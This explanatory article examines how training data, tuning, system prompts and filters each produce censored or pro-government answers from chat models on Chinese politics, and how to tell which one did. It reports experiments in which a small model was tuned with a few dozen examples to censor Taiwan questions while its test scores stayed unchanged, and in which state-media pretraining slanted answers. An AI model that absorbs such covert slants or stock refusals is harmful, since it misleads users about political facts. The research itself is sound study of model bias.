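# How the wording of an AI model's answer misleads about whether data, tuning or a filter produced it

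## How training data, tuning and filters can produce the same answer

Chat services such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen run on large language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece. On some political questions these services refuse to answer, or give an account that favours one government. The model may have learned the slant from its training text, the developer may have trained it to answer that way, or separate software may have replaced its answer. Users cannot see which of these happened, so they judge by surface cues in the output, such as script, phrasing, tone or the wording of a refusal, but the same cue often fits several causes.

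Researchers have measured the problem most closely on topics that the Chinese government restricts, where both American and Chinese models give slanted answers. Some are official-line answers, which repeat a government's stated position in the language of its state media. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Other responses are stock refusals, which use fixed or nearly fixed wording, typically an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help. Readers cannot identify a single cause from either form. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions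 about Taiwan's sovereignty, records both flat refusals and evasive replies, and attributes Chinese restrictions to training and filtering together.

### One question, from keyboard to screen

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 questions to five Chinese LLM services, including "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", which asks about the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing. They decrypted the traffic between browser and server to find the stage at which each service blocked an answer (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026).

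An input filter checks the question first. A filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces a question or an answer. The input filters for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all stopped the Tiananmen question, in both simplified and traditional characters. The models never received it, so any refusal the user read came from the software around the model.

If the question passes, the service places it after a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user usually can't see. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), which argues that the methods for making models safe also serve censors, describes such prompts as setting the model's role, priorities and constraints. An operator could use one to order a refusal on Chinese political history, or to require the government's position. A model that would otherwise describe the killings might then follow the prompt instead.

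Many services next run a web search and add the results to the text the model processes. If the results repeat state media, a faithful summary will give the official line, whatever the model learned in training. Which pages come up varies by company. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu-Chat returned a link to Baidu's own site 45% of the time, while 22% of Doubao's results came from the news platform of its parent company, ByteDance. Search can also work against the official line, since the sites that came up most often included Wikipedia and the New York Times, both inaccessible in mainland China.

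The model itself starts to produce text only at this point. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how probable each next piece of text is, given the text before it. Training sets the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and becomes a base model. Corpus bias is a slant in answers that comes from what this text contains or lacks. If the corpus has many state accounts of June 1989 and few others, the official account becomes the most likely continuation of a Chinese question. If it has almost nothing on a subject, the result can be an admission of ignorance or a made-up answer. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. They note that completely inaccurate answers can come from sparse training data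 or from content filtering.

Tuning, or post-training, is the later training that shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. To turn a base model into a chat model, the developer trains it on sample instructions and replies, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the answers the developer prefers. Depending on which answers are rewarded, the model learns to respond to questions about Tiananmen with a stock refusal or with the state's official line. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not another filter around a neutral core.

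The model's weights give only probabilities, and the service generates text by sampling from them. The same question can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and an account of events on the next. An output filter may also scan the answer as the model generates it, cut it off and replace it with an error message or apology.

A filter, a tuned model and a model with a gap in its training data could each produce a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". DeepSeek's input block appeared on screen without any warning, and Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to distinguish it from a learned refusal. Pan and Xu counted refusals using a length limit of 100 characters and a list of such phrases. Their count agreed with human and machine judgements more than 90% of the time, but this method doesn't identify the source of a refusal.

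The value of a surface cue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the cue is under one origin than under another. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten filter messages and nine in ten tuned refusals open with an apology. The ratio is then 1, so the apology doesn't help tell them apart. Similarly, a translation artefact, which is wording or grammar in one language that shows the influence of another, may look foreign and still be about equally likely under each origin.

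### What makes one part the origin

The origin of an answer is the part of the system (training data, tuning, instructions or filter) whose removal or change would change the answer if everything else stayed fixed. This counterfactual definition follows the tradition of the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his basic condition for two actual events: *e* causally depends on *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. Lewis later added a version for processes that involve chance, which suits language models better. In that version, the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. A filter is therefore an origin of a refusal if turning it off substantially lowers the share of attempts that end in refusal, with the question, system prompt and weights unchanged. If each setting is tried only once,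 any difference may be due to chance.

Removing a filter or a system prompt is simple. Removing tuning means comparing the chat model with its base model, or training the chat model further. In Lin's version of the test, developers apply or remove fine-tuning while keeping external filters fixed, then check which behaviours change. Removing pretraining data means training again on a different corpus, which Ball and Hackemann regard as feasible only for organisations with very large resources.

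The result also depends on how one describes the answer. If undoing the tuning turns a refusal about Tiananmen into a paragraph of official history, tuning caused the refusal. But it was not the only reason the user learned nothing about the deaths, because the official history leaves them out too.

The test fails when two or more origins are each enough to produce the answer, which is called overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so the test wrongly suggests that neither throw mattered. Similarly, suppose that a system prompt orders a refusal and that tuning has also taught the model to refuse. The model will still refuse if the prompt is deleted,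 or if the model is retuned to stop refusing but the prompt stays in place. Mueller was writing about components inside a neural network, and said that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been found in large language models. It seems more likely among the parts of a chat service, where a company may install several safeguards against the same answer.

Masking is a different problem, caused by the order of the stages. An input filter that blocks the Tiananmen question stops the model from producing any answer, so nobody can observe what it would have written. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. In the Encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when she sees the first shoot. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died without her. Similarly, switching off an input filter may reveal a tuned refusal, and undoing the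 tuning may reveal an answer from the corpus that follows the official line. Mueller points out that simple removal finds the active cause but misses the backup until the active one is gone. So although a blocked question is good evidence of a filter, it is very poor evidence that the model would have answered candidly without one.

### Why the origins so often agree

In China, the law applies to a company's training data, tuning and filters, so all three can produce the same answer for the same legal reason. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources of data for pretraining and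 later "optimization training", and to work to improve the data's truth, accuracy and objectivity. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label training data. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to take measures such as stopping its generation or transmission and removing it. The provider must also correct the problem through measures such as further training, so one forbidden answer can lead to both a new block and a retuned model.

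The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, requires providers to reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter all training data before use. At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks. This figure applies to output before any other processing, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a filter. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. A separate chapter covers safety measures. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud were among the drafting organisations. The standard's American translators remark that it is unclear how strictly the authorities can enforce the more demanding rules.

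There are signs that China's internet regulator enforces its rules on training data, tuning and filters. Pan and Xu cite the regulator's own account of a campaign from April to July 2025, in which Baichuan gave up questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages, while two other firms improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive content. For tuning, Ball and Hackemann relay a report that the regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

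Companies also have an engineering reason to duplicate controls. Ablove and colleagues argue that training corpora are too large for anyone to remove every objectionable passage, and that models can in any case invent forbidden content in reply to harmless questions. Tuning is unreliable too, because users keep finding prompts that get around it. A company facing penalties for a single bad answer therefore has good reason to put a filter behind a model it has already trained to refuse, which can lead to overdetermination without anyone intending it.

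Censorship had also shaped the available text long before these rules existed. According to Pan and Xu, decades of deletion have left some information, such as accounts of protests and other collective action, largely absent from the Chinese digital text that developers use for training. The state also adds material, such as the "mainstream values corpus" that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed for training models. Even developers who don't want to censor anything could train models that reflect these omissions and additions.

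The effect of the 2023 law is harder to establish. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's comparison that predates it, refused about 10% of questions in Chinese, while the three later models refused 32% to 60%. Regulation could explain the difference, but so could ChatGLM's academic roots, and Pan and Xu say their observational design cannot prove the cause.

### What follows from the difference

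Some models have open weights, parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's service. Running a model this way avoids the company's filter, and Ablove and colleagues note that the blocking they measured is absent from the open versions. Learned refusals remain because they are part of the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) documents refusals on Chinese political topics by DeepSeek's R1 model when users run it on their own machines, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports the same behaviour in models distilled from R1, meaning trained on its outputs. A foreign company that builds a product on such weights may pass the restrictions on to its customers without knowing it.

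Ball and Hackemann call the effects of tuning "persistent" but shallower than those of pretraining, and say that further training can remove them. Missing knowledge is harder to fix, because a model cannot supply information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the conversation provides it. Someone who mistakes a gap in the corpus for a tuned refusal could train the refusal away and find that the model still cannot describe the event.

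Corpus bias also affects companies that don't use Chinese models. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so an American developer with no such service has no duty under them to change its training data. But its web corpus may still contain Chinese state media, which Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, link to more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions from commercial models. An American chatbot's answer that matches the Chinese government's position is therefore weak evidence that its developer made any decision about China.

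## Official-sounding answers learned from training data

A chatbot can answer a question about China in the set phrases of Chinese state media even if its developer never rewarded them, provided its training data contained enough copies. Readers may conclude that someone tuned it to do so, because slogans look deliberate, but officials may have made that choice of words years earlier, when they wrote the phrases and newspapers printed them.

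Most of the evidence for this comes from Waight and colleagues, who published six linked studies in *Nature* in May 2026. They say no single piece of evidence is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together.

### How a slogan becomes a likely continuation

If thousands of documents repeat a phrase word for word, pretraining on each copy adjusts the model's weights to make the same continuation more likely. Independent criticism of a policy usually varies more in its wording, so training on it spreads the effect over many possible sentences.

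Official Chinese prose is unusually uniform. One formula in the study begins with Xi Jinping Thought, followed by the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". Writers rarely change the order, so few endings are likely after the first half. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of consistently phrased text in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country.

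The language of the question matters because models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a character or part of a word. Chinese and English share few tokens, and Chinese sentences in the training text are mostly followed by more Chinese, so a Chinese question makes continuations learned from Chinese documents more likely. Earlier research cited in the *Nature* article found that some weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages, but also that models trained mostly on English use it as an intermediate step inside the model when processing other languages. What a model learns in one language can therefore still affect its answers in another.

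### State wording on ordinary websites

To estimate how much official wording developers might collect, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. They compared its roughly 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and the other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

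The researchers compared documents by the runs of five consecutive words they shared. Two documents with no shared runs score 0, identical documents score 1, and the researchers counted any pair scoring at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs. For sampled pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% contained text copied from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

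About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. By the same method, only 0.13% matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction-reading service. Most matching pages shared only passages with the state text, often because one page combined several items. The researchers think some pages came from outlets that had to carry the scripts, but that more matched because standard official language had spread across the Chinese internet. Their list of domains was incomplete, so 12% is probably too low. A developer who removed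 every site on the list would still have kept most of the matching documents.

This study can't show what is in ChatGPT's or Claude's training data, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed its exact composition. The presence of official text in training data also doesn't prove that it changes a model's answers.

### Added text and missing text

States can bias a corpus by adding text and by removing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the web has 100 documents about a protest, of which 20 give the official account. If censors delete 60 of the others, the official share rises from 20% to 50%, even though the state has published nothing new. A model trained after the deletion would learn from the same official documents as one trained before it, but from far fewer other accounts. Waight and colleagues describe both mechanisms, although their matching method can detect only the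 added text.

Text can be missing from training data for reasons other than censorship. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora for training language models. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, which they separated from outlets under state editorial control. In the English crawls, the controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

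The rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of web crawlers, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. State-owned outlets often have no paywall and, as Waight and colleagues point out, haven't faced the financial pressures that weakened the press in democracies. When newspapers protect their work from AI companies, government accounts of events may therefore make up a larger share of the news that remains.

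The 93% is a share of state media pages, not of all news or web pages. All state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. The trend also depends on how outlets are classified, because Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 status to every year. With the 2022 classifications, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues found that 0.2% of pages came from state media, compared with 1.64% in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, but much of the gap could come from how they counted. Li's team identified pages by web address, which misses official passages copied onto other sites. Even by this narrower count, state media supplied a large share of pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. More than half of those pages came from controlled outlets.

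English text also contains Chinese state media. The dataset has 2.35 million English pages from Chinese outlets and 419,000 in other languages, although differences in crawling and filtering may explain part of the gap.

To measure the effect of state media in search results, Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles to consult on 720 questions about disputed territories. In 8 of 16 test settings, the models agreed with Wikipedia about who controls a territory less often with the articles than without them. They agreed more often in 2 settings.

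### Phrases that models have memorised

Companies keep their commercial training corpora secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of them in the models' output. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text almost exactly. This is rare. They cite an estimate that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, memorised about 1% of its training data. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise repeated passages.

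The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 993 phrases typical of the other text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real ending. They measured the edit distance between the two, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4, which allows at most seven changes for an ending of 20 characters.

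The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. Several of the published examples of ordinary phrases are legal notices, such as a statement that the site doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. By this measure, the models had memorized Communist Party formulas at least as well as the standard text that Chinese websites copy from one another.

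A model might also complete a phrase it had never encountered if the ending were easy to guess. To test this, the researchers measured how much the phrases' continuations varied in CulturaX. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so predictability is unlikely to explain the result.

They also tried longer passages, choosing three random sentences from each of 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 passages. Four of the models completed Xi Jinping's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after a passenger plane caught fire in Moscow. Xi's message to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion, which is also on the list, expresses condolences in almost the same words. A model could therefore have completed one message after learning the formula from others, so an individual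 match doesn't prove that the model trained on that article.

Memorisation is good evidence that official wording was in the training data, but it doesn't show which website the wording came from or whether it affects the model's judgements. The rates don't measure how much state media a model has memorised overall, because the researchers chose phrases that were likely to be repeated.

*Memorization Evidence*, the project page for the *Nature* paper, reports a later test of ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test found higher rates in newer and larger models, but changes to the method make newer and older models harder to compare. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring accepts a match anywhere in the output, so a longer output has more chances to match.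 Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within the same model is safer, because both sets get the same treatment.

### Adding state media to one model

The best way to test the effect of state media would be to train the same large model with and without it. That was too expensive, so Waight and colleagues further pretrained an existing model, Meta's Llama 2 13B. Its original corpus contained little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media.

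The researchers trained three versions of the original model on different Chinese texts. The first received news scripted by the government. The second received news that the government had not scripted, taken from the same state-controlled press and matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third received general web text from CulturaX, after the researchers had removed documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media. Each version trained on 64,000 examples in total. All three, and the original model, then received the same tuning on instructions almost entirely in English.

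The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. After only 6,400 examples, the version trained on scripted news won almost 80% of its comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but by less.

One of the questions was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web text both said yes. The version trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also said no and called China a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

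The change came from the additional pretraining text, which was the only difference between the versions. They all had the same tuning, and nobody had rewarded any of them for defending the Chinese government. But a reader who saw only the last answer might well suspect political tuning.

Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese characters also affected answers in other languages. Among these, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. This order matches how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became more favourable, but the change was smaller than in Chinese.

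The additional pretraining had a weaker effect when the researchers repeated the experiment with the tuning instructions translated into Chinese. The content of the instructions was the same, so even tuning with no political purpose can hide part of a corpus bias, depending on its language.

The results held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment shows that pretraining on state media can cause this kind of slant, but not how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's slant it causes. Later training examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, and the state media came last in the experiment. A company would normally mix such text with much more material, in proportions that outsiders don't know.

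### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this with GPT-3.5, asking each question in both languages and translating the answers so that both were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know each answer's original language, chose the one that reflected better on the subject.

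For questions about China, judges chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from chance. This control makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is simply more positive about everything in Chinese. The 52.8% is an average, though, and judges tended to favour the Chinese answer on some of the control questions and the English answer on others.

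The team extended the test to four models and six countries and used language models as judges. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Some models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

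These percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable than the other, not how favourable either one is. If both answers are critical, the milder one still counts as more favourable, so a rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the answers repeat the official line.

Questions written for an experiment may differ from what people really ask, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This makes it more likely that ordinary users encounter the difference, but using real questions instead of invented ones doesn't make its cause any easier to identify.

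### The pattern in 37 other countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 other countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live. Text in Turkmen, for example, is more likely to reflect the media of one state than text in Spanish, which people write in many countries. The team gave four models 4,941 prompts about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with each country's score in the World Press Freedom Index.

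The less free a country's press was, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in that country's language. For countries with the freest media, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models tended to be more critical in the national language. The GPT result fits the idea that censored text is missing from the training data, since a free press publishes criticism that censors elsewhere would remove.

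The relationship also held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It generally disappeared when the prompts concerned the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, but models tended to give somewhat more favorable answers about China in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries, which also differ in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how well models handle their languages, so it can't show that state media caused the difference in any one country.

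The researchers also replicated the memorisation, two-language and cross-country results with the newest models available at publication. Every newer model they tested gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The finding is therefore not limited to older models such as GPT-3.5, although the causes are no easier to observe in the newer ones.

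### Could ordinary sentiment or tuning explain the difference?

People may write more warmly about their own country without the state's involvement. A model trained on Chinese text would then describe China more favourably even if the government had never scripted an article. The Llama experiment gives this idea some support, because general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable. But censors had already shaped what could appear online, and removing close matches to two collections doesn't remove every trace of official language, so that text isn't a clean sample of private opinion.

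National feeling alone can't easily explain the rest. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, though both were in Chinese and came from the same press. In the freest countries, the national language generally did not produce the more favourable answer. If people everywhere wrote more kindly about their own countries, it should have done so in Norway as well as in Turkmenistan. National feeling probably contributes to the gap between Chinese and English answers, but no study has measured how much.

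Differences in tuning are harder to rule out. A company might tune its model mostly in English, reward different answers in Chinese, or hire raters whose views differ between the two languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that these are hard for outsiders to separate.

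The Llama experiment shows that the gap can appear without any difference in tuning, since all versions had the same instructions. For tuning to explain the cross-country results, its effects would have to follow press freedom across dozens of languages. OpenAI and Anthropic seem unlikely to have both arranged this on purpose. It could happen by accident if the languages with less tuning were mostly those of countries with less press freedom. But small languages appear at both ends of the press freedom index, with Estonian and Icelandic near the top and Tajik and Turkmen near the bottom. This makes an accident a less convincing explanation, though only the companies know how much tuning each language received.

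Tuning and biased training data can also work together. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both languages. Evidence that training data affects American models' answers doesn't rule out deliberate tuning in a Chinese model.

Companies could also close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model processes it, or by tuning the model until its answers agree across languages. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove the gap but not its cause. A model that gives the same answer in Chinese and English may therefore still have learned that answer partly from state media.

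## Answers and refusals put there by tuning

A developer can tune a model to recite a government's account, change the subject or repeat one fixed apology. Readers can mistake the recitation for something the model absorbed from state media in pretraining, and the apology for a filter's message. Much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1, because anyone can run its weights without DeepSeek's filters. R1 is also a reasoning model, so it normally writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and researchers can compare the two.

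### How examples and rewards teach a model to refuse

Tuning usually starts with supervised examples, which make every token of the developer's chosen answer more probable after a given question. If a developer pairs a thousand questions about Tiananmen with the same apology, the model soon produces that apology almost word for word, as it does with text repeated in pretraining. A developer who instead writes a thousand different paragraphs with the same message teaches the model the message and the style, so it writes a new paragraph each time.

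Many developers then train on preferences. A person or another model compares two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards the model's own answers, so the model can learn to refuse without anyone writing a refusal for it. If detailed answers about a dissident score badly and a polite change of subject scores well, the model learns to change the subject, in whatever words its earlier training made likely.

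Companies combine these methods in different orders. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for two model families. Tulu 3's developers, who published its tuning data, trained it on supervised examples, then on preferences, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1 on examples of reasoning, used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning, selected good outputs for another supervised round, and finished with more general reinforcement learning. A political refusal could have entered at several of these stages.

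Refusal training is also routine, so a trained refusal is not in itself a sign of political censorship. Tulu 3's safety examples, for instance, cover 36 topics, from fraud to questions about the assistant's personal preferences.

*R1dacted* measured how few examples it takes to teach a model political censorship. The experiment retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's answers giving the official line on Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

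The researchers then compared the two forms of censorship, using ten training examples for each. With randomly chosen prose answers, the model censored 82% of the new questions. With one fixed refusal in place of the prose, the rate rose to 98.5%. They suggest that an identical sentence is easier for a model to memorise. A developer can therefore produce either form with very little data, and a fixed refusal can come from tuning alone, without a filter. The experiment covered one topic and one small model, which a Chinese company had already tuned, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

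As the researchers trained the model on more Taiwan examples, it also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese topics. It began to skip its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics, although it still answered them. A refusal that comes from tuning is therefore weak evidence that the developer meant the model to refuse questions on that subject.

### Patriotic prose and stock refusals from R1

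*R1dacted* studies R1 itself, starting from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. The paper derives 96 sensitive categories from these articles, then collects questions on those categories from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o.

The team also had to exclude ordinary safety refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, largely because many of the prompts asked for something harmful. Anyone who tested only a Chinese model on that collection could have mistaken general safety training for political censorship. The team therefore dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 remaining English prompts that R1 censored.

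R1 answered 97.3% of these prompts with the official line and the other 2.7% with a stock refusal. Its reasoning section was empty in both cases. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it called the island "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and predicted complete reunification under the Communist Party. When asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised and described itself as an assistant designed to give helpful and harmless responses.

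The two answers seem to come from different parts of the system. The Taiwan answer resembles the state phrases that Waight and colleagues found American models had memorized, so a reader might attribute it to the training corpus. The Tiananmen answer looks like a message from a filter, but the researchers were testing the released weights outside DeepSeek's chat service.

Whether R1 replied in prose or with a fixed apology also depended on the question. It refused 7.8% of the questions written by GPT-4o, which were short and direct, but only 1.0% of those from Twitter. The weights were the same in both cases, so a switch from prose to a fixed apology doesn't mean that a different part of the system produced the answer.

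R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated the archived articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics. The researchers conclude that direct questions are more likely to trigger censorship than tasks such as translation. That fits tuning on pairs of questions and answers, although a bias in the training corpus might also matter less when an article supplies the facts.

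Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, behaved very differently from R1. It clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it, also outside its official chat service. Training on Chinese text evidently doesn't make R1's behaviour inevitable, though the two companies' training data may differ in ways that outsiders can't check.

When the team translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have put more effort into some languages during tuning. But training data with more official text in Chinese than in Farsi could produce a similar order, so the ranking doesn't show whether tuning or data caused the differences. The 100% rate in English isn't comparable, because the researchers had kept only prompts that R1 censored in English.

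### The gap between R1 and V3

A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, gives better evidence for tuning. DeepSeek built both models on the same pretrained base, so they share the same pretraining data. *R1dacted* tested V3 on the same prompts through Microsoft's cloud service.

| Response to the 10,030 prompts | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Official-line answer | 97.3% | 12.92% |
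| Stock refusal | 2.7% | 0.48% |
| Neither | 0% (by selection) | 86.6% |

If the shared corpus were enough to produce the official-line answers, V3 should have given far more of them, so the difference must have arisen mostly after pretraining. But the table exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored, regardless of how V3 responded.

Choosing test questions by one model's responses can make that model appear to censor more than another. Suppose two models each censor 50 of the same 100 questions, and both censor 30 of them. If a researcher keeps only the 50 that the first model censored, the first model scores 100% and the second 60%, although they censor equally often. Selecting by the second model's responses would reverse the result.

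Another test in the study helps correct for this. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all, and did not select them by R1's reaction. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in another 20. The lowest rate they mention is 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation that led to mass famine. Given these figures, R1's average across the categories should be about 95% or higher, so its heavy censorship was clearly not a product of the selection.

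The team didn't give the new questions to V3, but a rough estimate is possible. V3 censored 13.4% of the prompts that R1 censored. If R1 censors 95% of all such questions, V3 would censor about 13% of them (0.95 × 13.4%), or at most about 18% if it also censored all of the remaining 5%. This assumes that the new questions resemble the posts from Reddit and Twitter, which nobody has checked. Still, selection would have to matter much more than this to explain a gap between 95% and 18%.

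Tuning probably explains most of the difference, but it isn't necessarily the origin of every official-line answer. V3 is also a tuned model, and its 13% could come from the corpus, from its own tuning or from both. The comparison also doesn't show where R1's phrases came from. The developer may have written them into examples, or tuning may have made phrases from the corpus much more likely. Tuning counts as an origin in either case, because different tuning would have changed R1's answer. Only DeepSeek's training records could show whether it meant R1 to be so much stricter than V3.

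### Why missing reasoning is a poor clue

A user might take R1's empty reasoning section for a sign of censorship, supposing that something cut the model off before it could reason or that the missing reasoning caused the refusal. Rager and colleagues tested this cue on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

In a sample of 300 responses, balanced between refusals and other answers, the model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. However, only 60% of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Communist Party's position.

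If the set contained 150 refusals and 150 other answers, about 144 of the refusals had no reasoning. These made up 60% of all responses without reasoning, so there were about 240 such responses, and 96 of them were not refusals. The model therefore skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals and about 64% of other answers, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In this set, missing reasoning was only weak evidence that a response was a refusal. It would be even weaker evidence of what produced the response, since reasoning was also missing from answers that had nothing to do with politics.

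The researchers next forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered, and it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself. More likely, the model learned to skip its reasoning and to refuse from the same tuning examples. The Taiwan experiment fits this explanation. After tuning on censored examples without reasoning, the small Qwen model skipped its reasoning on science questions but still answered them.

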